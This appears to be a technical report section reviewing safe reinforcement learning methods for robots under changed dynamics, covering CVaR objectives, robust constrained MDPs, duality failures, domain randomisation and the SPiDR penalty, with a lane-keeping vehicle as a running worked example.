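Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to generate 51 possible returns for each state and action, then trained the policy to raise the average of the lowest returns. They tested policies on three simulated walking and running robots, adding random noise to the motor forces and running 1,000 episodes at each noise level. In all three tasks, a policy trained on the lowest returns withstood the noise better than one trained on the mean return.

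However, the tails were very large. The best policy for the half-cheetah used the lowest 90% of returns, ignoring only the luckiest tenth, and the best policy for the walker used the lowest 50%. These results may show that it helps to disregard unusually good luck, but they provide little evidence about preventing rare disasters. Singh and colleagues chose tasks with a large penalty for falling and published the whole distribution of returns, but they did not report how often the robots fell.

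*WCSAC*, a 2021 algorithm by Qisong Yang and colleagues, instead constrains the tail of the safety cost, so rare violations count even when they don't affect the return. In the example above, if each violating episode has a safety cost of 1, the CVaR of the safety cost at α = 0.01 rises from 0.1 to 0.5. But if every violation has the same safety cost, such an algorithm enforces only a chance constraint.

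### Training on generated bad luck

Bad episodes are rare, so Foffano and colleagues generate them with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. Their model starts from a state the robot has visited and produces a trajectory of ten time steps. A second network predicts the total reward of the partly denoised trajectory and pushes each denoising step towards a lower reward. The policy then trains on these trajectories.

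The size of each push depends on α. Foffano and colleagues divide the permitted ratio of 1/α equally among the denoising steps and argue that the likelihood ratio of the finished trajectory cannot exceed 1/α. In their proof, they check the ratio only at the centre of each pushed distribution. About half the samples lie further out, where the ratio is larger, so the bound does not hold.

The method does limit the total KL divergence to ln(1/α), because the push at each of the N denoising steps contributes at most ln(1/α)/N. This is the limit for EVaR, not CVaR, and it permits worse trajectories than CVaR would. It also applies separately to each ten-step trajectory, whereas CVaR over a 1,000-step episode would apply a single limit to the whole episode.

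In the unchanged environment, the method had the highest average return on three of five tasks and tied for the highest on a fourth. On the hopper, its average return was 3,280, slightly below the 3,347 of PolyGRAD, the same kind of model without the adversarial pushes. Adding the pushes therefore did not noticeably reduce the return in the unchanged environment. Training took 92 hours on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 62 hours for PolyGRAD and half an hour on a laptop for PPO.

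Foffano and colleagues then changed body mass, friction, gravity and motor strength, often by much more than a few per cent. Their method usually still had the highest return, though it did worse under some extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart in a balancing task. When they gave the competing methods twice as much training data, one designed for worst-case dynamics did better on the walker under changed physics. Some of the others did worse than before, probably because longer training fitted them too closely to the original physics.

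The published hyperparameter tables do not list α. The study measured only returns, so it cannot show whether rare violations became more or less frequent.

### How little data the tail contains

| Study | Tail fraction | Change | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | 0.11 | Obstacles displaced | 5 failures in 400 runs instead of over 120 |
| Singh and colleagues | 0.9 and 0.5 for the best policies in two tasks | Noise in motor forces | Not measured |
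| Ying and colleagues | Not stated | Mass, observation noise | Not measured |
| Foffano and colleagues | Not stated | Mass, friction, gravity, motor strength | Not measured |

The stated fractions are far larger than the probability of a rare violation. If 1 episode in 10,000 contains a violation and α is 0.1, only 1 in 1,000 of the tail episodes contains one. The policy then learns mainly from episodes that were unlucky but safe. From these it can learn to avoid violations that develop gradually out of ordinary bad luck, but not violations caused by a separate fault, such as a steering motor that is too weak only when the car is far from the middle of the lane.

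A smaller α makes the tail more relevant but leaves less data. Only the worst fraction α of episodes contributes to the gradient of CVaR, so at α = 0.01 a batch of 1,000 contains ten useful episodes. Singh and colleagues' estimator rounds the number of tail samples down, so with 51 samples and α = 0.01 it has none to learn from.

CVaR estimates also become less precise as α shrinks. If costs are normally distributed, estimating CVaR at α = 0.01 takes about 21 times as many episodes as estimating the mean to the same absolute error. At α = 0.001, it takes about 144 times as many.

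Assuming a distribution avoids this problem but can understate the risk. Singh and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that assumes returns are normally distributed so that it can calculate CVaR from the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in 1 episode per 1,000 and no cost otherwise. The true CVaR at α = 0.001 is 100, but the normal formula gives 10.7.

CVaR can change a great deal after a shift, even if it was computed exactly for the nominal environment. As with the Wasserstein sets for chance constraints, a small average movement r can be concentrated entirely on the worst outcomes, and this can change CVaR by up to r/α.

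How much CVaR changes also depends on the quantity it measures. When gusts grow 10% stronger, the CVaR of the lane-keeping vehicle's deviation rises by exactly 10% at every α. The same change makes violations 4.4 times as frequent per step. The CVaR of a per-step cost that is 1 outside the limit and 0 inside it rises by the same factor, as long as α is larger than the violation probability. An operator who tracks the CVaR of the deviation would see a 10% increase and could miss the fourfold rise in violations.

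## Worst-case cost constraints and what they give up in return

A limit on CVaR protects against shifted environments only indirectly, through the bad episodes of the nominal one. With a worst-case constraint, the engineer instead states which cases matter and requires the safety limit to hold in all of them. (All numbers without a source in this section are calculations for this report.)

### Worst trajectory, worst environment, or both

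"Worst case" can refer to the trajectory, the environment or both.

| Requirement | Trajectories | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure constraint | Every possible one | The nominal one |
| Robust constraint | The average | Every one in the ambiguity set |
| Robust almost-sure constraint | Every possible one | Every one in the ambiguity set |

An *almost-sure constraint* requires the total cost of an episode to stay within its limit with probability 1. Sauté RL, a 2022 method by Aivar Sootla and colleagues, is meant to satisfy this constraint. According to As and colleagues, the method includes the running total of costs in the state and penalises the reward once that total exceeds the limit. The policy can then choose actions based on how close the total is to the limit, and act more cautiously when little room remains.

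The lane-keeping vehicle cannot satisfy an almost-sure constraint that forbids all violations, because normally distributed gusts have no maximum size. If no gust could push it more than b units per step, its deviation would be bounded. Its steering removes a tenth of the deviation at every step, so the worst run of gusts would take it up to 10b units from the middle. It is therefore guaranteed to stay within 4 units only if b is at most 0.4, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise in the original example.

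Such a guarantee holds under any shift that only changes how often possible outcomes occur, because the shift can't make an impossible violation possible. It no longer holds when the shift introduces new outcomes. If gusts of 0.44 units appear, the vehicle can reach 4.4. A robust almost-sure constraint would include these gusts in advance, and the vehicle would meet it if its steering removed 11% of the deviation instead of 10%.

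A *robust constraint* limits the average cost in every environment in the set, but it does not keep the probability of a violation near its nominal value. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle may spend an average of at most one step per 1,000-step episode outside its lane, for all gusts up to 20% stronger than nominal. At its original speed, it averages 0.06 such steps in the nominal environment and 0.86 in the worst one, so it satisfies the constraint. But in the worst environment it is outside its lane 13.5 times as often, and the share of episodes with a violation rises from 4% to about 40%.

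A stricter limit on expected unsafe steps caps the violation probability at a lower value. By Boole's inequality, a limit of 0.01 keeps the per-episode violation probability at or below 1% in every environment. However, the violation factor can still be 100 if the nominal probability is 1 in 10,000.

### The adversary's choice at every state

With U as the ambiguity set of transition models, the robust constrained MDP is to find the policy π that

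maximises min over P in U of J(π, P) subject to max over P in U of J_C(π, P) ≤ d.

J and J_C are the expected return and expected cost, as before, but now they depend on the transition model P as well.

If U can be any set at all, even calculating the worst-case cost of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. Most researchers therefore use *rectangular* sets, in which an imaginary adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. The worst-case future cost C then satisfies

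C(s) = c(s, a) + γ × max over p in U(s, a) of E[ C(s′) ],

where a is the policy's action in state s, U(s, a) is the set of possible distributions for the next state, and s′ is drawn from p. A computer can solve this equation by repeated substitution.

The set is convenient in this way, but it contains environments that cannot exist. A real side wind might blow steadily from the left or from the right, but a rectangular set also contains a wind that always blows the vehicle away from the middle, whichever side the vehicle is on. When the wind pushes the lane-keeping vehicle by 0.05 units per step, violations are 3.7 times as frequent under the steady wind and about 5 times as frequent under the impossible one.

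An *s-rectangular* set is less pessimistic because the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) goes further by linking the transitions of different states. Its optimal policy had better worst-case and nominal rewards than the optimal policy for an s-rectangular set.

### Two worst environments at once

The environment with the lowest return is not necessarily the one with the highest cost. Suppose the motor of the vehicle with the optimised speed can run up to 5% faster or slower than commanded. A slow motor lowers the return, while a fast one increases violations. To stay at 100 violations per million steps with the fastest motor, the policy has to command a speed 4.8% lower than before, which reduces its return with an accurate motor from 101.8 to 97.0.

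With the slowest motor, the return is 92.1. In a robust constrained MDP, the worst-case return is therefore 92.1 and the worst-case violation rate is 100 per million, although no single motor produces both.

Using different worst cases for return and cost complicates the usual training method. Lagrangian algorithms maximise J − λ(J_C − d), where J is the average return, J_C is the average cost and d is the cost limit, and they adjust the penalty λ as they learn. In an ordinary constrained MDP, both averages come from the same environment, so the algorithm can merge reward r and cost c into a single reward, r − λc, and solve a standard reinforcement learning problem. In the robust version, J comes from the environment with the slow motor and J_C from the one with the fast motor, so the algorithm can't merge them into a single reward in one environment.

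This difficulty does not arise without the constraint. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for suitable rectangular sets of transition models, some policy and some model form an equilibrium, in which the policy is optimal for the model and the model is the worst one for the policy.

### Duality and convergence

Lagrangian methods rely on *strong duality*, which means choosing the best penalty first and the policy second gives the same value as solving the constrained problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example where strong duality fails.

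In the first state, the system earns the main reward of 1 per step. In the second, it earns a second reward, whose discounted total must reach a threshold. The policy can either stay in the first state or try to move to the second, from which it always returns one step later. Each attempt succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. The worst success probability for the main reward is 75%, because the system then leaves the first state most often, but the worst for the required reward is 25%.

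With a discount factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, the best policy earns 1.727, while the Lagrangian calculation gives 1.755. (Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a threshold of 1, but no policy in their example can exceed 0.22.) The gap of 0.028 disappears if the controller may choose randomly before each episode between always staying and always trying to move, with a 45% chance of always trying to move. Whether duality holds can therefore depend on which policies the engineer allows. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) claims that it holds, and Ma and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that paper's different class of policies.

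*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) attributes the problem to a possible loss of convexity. The achievable patterns of visits to states and actions form a convex set in an ordinary constrained MDP, but they may not when each policy has its own worst-case environment.

Even where duality holds, training can get stuck at a poor policy. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, constructed a problem with only two environments in which the gradients of the objective and the constraint cancel at such a policy. Every small change to that policy makes the penalised objective worse, although a much better policy exists. The loss is at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), which for γ = 0.99 is 18.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

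To fix this, the algorithm sets a target for the objective, finds whichever requirement the policy currently violates most, and improves only that one instead of adding the gradients. If it can meet all the requirements, it tries a more ambitious target. In tests with five constraints and ten random seeds, it quickly found policies that met the constraints, while a Lagrangian algorithm failed to do so for one type of ambiguity set.

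The paper also claimed to prove that this algorithm always finds a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum has since withdrawn the claim. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues showed why a simple repair is unlikely. With two possible environments and no constraint, a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 can be better than all its neighbours, while a distant policy has a cost of 0.1. They also proved that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard even when the set of transition models is rectangular.

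Ma and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. When the policy violates a constraint, their algorithm tries to reduce the violation; otherwise it tries to increase the return. After T updates, the remaining error is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the width of the ambiguity set, which is the largest total variation distance between any two of its models. Longer training does not remove this second term, and the tolerated constraint violation contains a similar one. An earlier version of the proof left it out.

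These results are less discouraging for safety than they sound, because they apply to finding a good policy, not to checking a finished one. If the set is rectangular and the problem is small enough to list its states, the engineer can still calculate a policy's exact worst-case cost and reject the policy if that cost is too high. For a neural network that controls a robot, the worst-case cost is itself a learned estimate, so the check is no longer exact.

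### Robust objectives for simulated robots

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to apply the idea to simulated robots. They first trained ordinary constrained policies on ten tasks and then changed features such as the length of a pole or of a robot's thigh. Before the changes, the policies met their cost limits on average. As the changes grew, return fell and cost rose above the limit.

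They then compared several training objectives on six tasks. The ambiguity set contained three altered versions of each robot, and the tests used nine or ten others. *Robust return* protects only the reward against the worst environment in the set, *robust constraint* protects only the cost, and *R3C* protects both. A *soft-robust* version of R3C uses the average return over the set instead of the worst. The table gives the average return, out of a possible 1,000, and the average overshoot, which is how far the mean cost per step exceeded its limit. D4PG and DMPO are the two underlying learning algorithms.

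| Objective | D4PG: return, overshoot | DMPO: return, overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint | 673, 0.18 | 599, 0.19 |
| Robust return | 708, 0.17 | 686, 0.19 |
| Robust constraint | 684, 0.11 | 674, 0.12 |
| R3C | 734, 0.10 | 752, 0.10 |
| Soft-robust R3C | 723, 0.12 | – |

Making the return robust hardly reduced the overshoot, so robustness of reward cannot replace robustness of cost. R3C cut the overshoot by almost half and also raised the return by 9% with one algorithm and 26% with the other. The reported spreads in return range from 57 to 93 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

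The robust policies still broke their limits. Where the main text lists a limit, it is 0.1 or 0.115, so an overshoot of 0.10 means the average cost was roughly double the limit. Violations at this level are far from rare, and Mankowitz and colleagues did not measure the probability of a violation per episode.

During training, the robot moved only in the nominal environment. At each step, the simulator also calculated where each altered robot would have gone next, and the algorithm used the worst of these next states for its estimates. The altered robot that produced the worst state could differ from step to step, as if a leg were long at one moment and short the next. This may be why, in a walking task with altered thighs, the robust policies kept their cost well below the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues call this behavior possibly overconservative.

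### Why randomising the simulator is not enough

*Domain randomisation* is the more common way to prepare a robot for an imperfectly known world. The engineer trains the policy in many simulators with randomly varied friction, mass or motor strength, and requires the average cost across them to stay within the limit.

The average violation rate can be low even when the rate in one environment is high. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle is equally likely to meet gusts at 90%, 100% or 110% of nominal strength, and is outside its limit in 9, 63 or 277 steps per million, respectively. The average is 116, so the vehicle would satisfy a limit of 120 on the average, even though its rate in the strongest gusts is more than twice 120.

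Another failure appears in an example from As and colleagues. A robot chooses between two actions, and either may lead to a state that earns reward but is unsafe. In every simulator, the first action leads there 60% of the time and the second 50%. In reality, the figures are 70% and 60%. If the constraint allows 60%, the optimiser picks the first action because it earns more and exactly meets the limit in simulation, and the real robot then breaks the limit. Randomising over the simulators does not help, because they all have the same error.

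In an experiment with a simulated race car, the training simulator used a simple model of steering, whereas the test simulator included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. Widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make the car safe, because no value of that parameter reproduces the missing tyre forces.

### A penalty for uncertain states

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps domain randomisation but makes the cost pessimistic. Its starting point is the bound mentioned earlier, based on the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real transitions:

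real cost ≤ simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average distance.

The average is over the states the policy visits in simulation, and L is the greatest rate at which the expected future cost can change with the state. If γ = 0.99, the average error is one millimetre per step, and the expected future cost changes by at most 10 per metre, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by about 1.

The engineer knows neither the real next state nor L, so SPiDR replaces the second term with the disagreement between simulators. At every training step:

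1. The policy acts in one of the randomised simulators.
2. Several other simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. The algorithm adds up the variances of their predictions over all components of the state, multiplies the sum by a constant λ, and adds the result to the cost of that step.

If three simulators place the car at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and their other predictions match, the variance is 0.0067. With λ = 45, a value that worked on the real car, this adds 0.3 to the step's cost. The policy learns to avoid states where the simulators' predictions differ, such as when a robot is about to lose its balance.

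The proof of safety requires the penalty to be at least as large as the true error term. Work by As and colleagues shows that disagreement among the simulators can bound the distance, but only up to an additional term for how far reality lies from the whole family of simulators. The algorithm does not add this term to the cost, so λ has to be large enough to make up for it. Where all the simulators give the same wrong answer, the variance is zero and no value of λ helps.

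As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained five policies for each setting in simulation, then ran each one five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 for each step in which a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both machines. Domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality.

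SPiDR's extra caution did little to reduce reward. The car earned more reward with SPiDR than with domain randomisation, because the less cautious policies often drove past the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moving from simulation to reality. In six simulated tasks with a mismatch between training and testing, SPiDR met the constraint every time and domain randomisation never did.

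A simpler alternative is to train with a lower cost limit. On the real car, even a limit of zero in simulation did not keep the cost within the actual limit, because the algorithm failed to find a policy that met it. SPiDR also improved Sauté RL. In a pole-balancing task with changed dynamics, Sauté RL exceeded its cost limit but met it once As and colleagues added a large enough penalty.

All these results concern average cost, and five or ten trials per policy are far too few to measure a rare failure.

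### Between the average and the worst environment

An engineer can also choose a level of caution between domain randomisation and a full worst case. Queeney and Benosman's method, *risk-averse model uncertainty* (RAMU), applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the uncertainty about the environment. For the three gust strengths above, the average number of violations per million steps is 116 over all environments, 170 over the worst two thirds, and 277 over the worst third, which is only the windiest environment. Lowering the fraction of worst environments included in the average therefore moves the requirement smoothly from the average to the worst case.

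RAMU does this inside the estimates of future reward and cost, using data from only one training environment. As and colleagues found that it performed about as well as SPiDR on standard simulated tasks but much worse on the simulated race car. With RAMU, the real Go1 followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The researchers used RAMU's default settings and did not combine it with domain randomisation, which they suspect would have helped.

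Earlier methods for moving a safe policy out of the laboratory guaranteed safety only if the dynamics relevant to safety stayed the same. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (ICLR 2025) instead makes the policy robust in a controlled environment, where violations do no harm, and then proves that the transfer is safe under an assumption about the new dynamics. In its experiments, the policies were also safe after the dynamics changed. As with SPiDR, the guarantee depends on a correct assumption about how far the real environment differs.

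### How much return robustness costs

The measured effect of worst-case methods on return varies widely, although critics often call them too conservative. R3C raised the return on altered robots, and SPiDR raised it on the real car. Both comparisons were made after the shift, when the ordinary policy had already lost some performance. The loss in return from robustness appears in the nominal environment. Mankowitz and colleagues do not tabulate the return there, but Liu and colleagues do, and they found that adversarial training lowered it by 11 to 49%.

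For the lane-keeping vehicle, the loss in return can be calculated for a set of gusts of any size. In the table, the policy drives as fast as it can while keeping violations at or below 100 per million steps for every gust in the set. The last three columns show violations per million steps.

| Gusts covered | Nominal return | Nominal gusts | Gusts 10% stronger | Gusts 20% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
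| Nominal only | 101.8 | 100 | 405 | 1,190 |
| Up to 5% stronger | 97.0 | 44 | 204 | 663 |
| Up to 10% stronger | 92.6 | 19 | 100 | 362 |
| Up to 20% stronger | 84.9 | 3 | 22 | 100 |

Guarding against each additional per cent of gust strength lowers the vehicle's return by a little less than one per cent. If the gusts never strengthen, the vehicle has given up this return for more safety than was required.

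The table also shows that the violation factor can be misleading for a robust policy. When gusts grow 20% stronger, violations increase 12-fold for the policy that covers only nominal gusts and 33-fold for the robust policy, which covers all of them. The robust policy is still far safer because it starts from 3 violations per million instead of 100.

### When the true change lies outside the set

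A worst-case guarantee applies only to the environments in its set, but protection often declines gradually outside it. The vehicle prepared for gusts up to 10% stronger fails its requirement when they are 20% stronger, with 362 violations per million, but it would have had 1,190 without that preparation.

The margin can also help against a different kind of change. If the weak steering motor from the earlier example replaces the stronger gusts, the same vehicle is outside its limit in about 114 steps per million, compared with about 491 for the vehicle without a robust constraint. But driving more slowly doesn't help with an intermittent fault that throws the vehicle off the road at any speed. The engineer needs to include changes of that kind in the set from the start or add another safeguard, such as a runtime shield that reacts to them.

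Mankowitz and colleagues chose their sets of environments by hand, which they note is common practice because engineers usually know which parts of a machine vary. Measurements of wear, load and friction across a fleet can supply the ranges for these parts. Testing in environments outside the set, as Mankowitz and colleagues did, then shows whether the ranges are wide enough. The set can't always be made very large to be safe, because at some size no policy meets the constraint in every environment.

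In SPiDR, As and colleagues set the equivalent constant, λ, partly on the real robot. They first choose λ so that the penalty is about as large as the cost. They then deploy the most cautious policy and lower λ step by step until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first deployment can be safe without any real data if the initial λ is large enough. But lowering λ uses up the safety margin, which leaves little of it for a worn motor or a slippery floor the next day.
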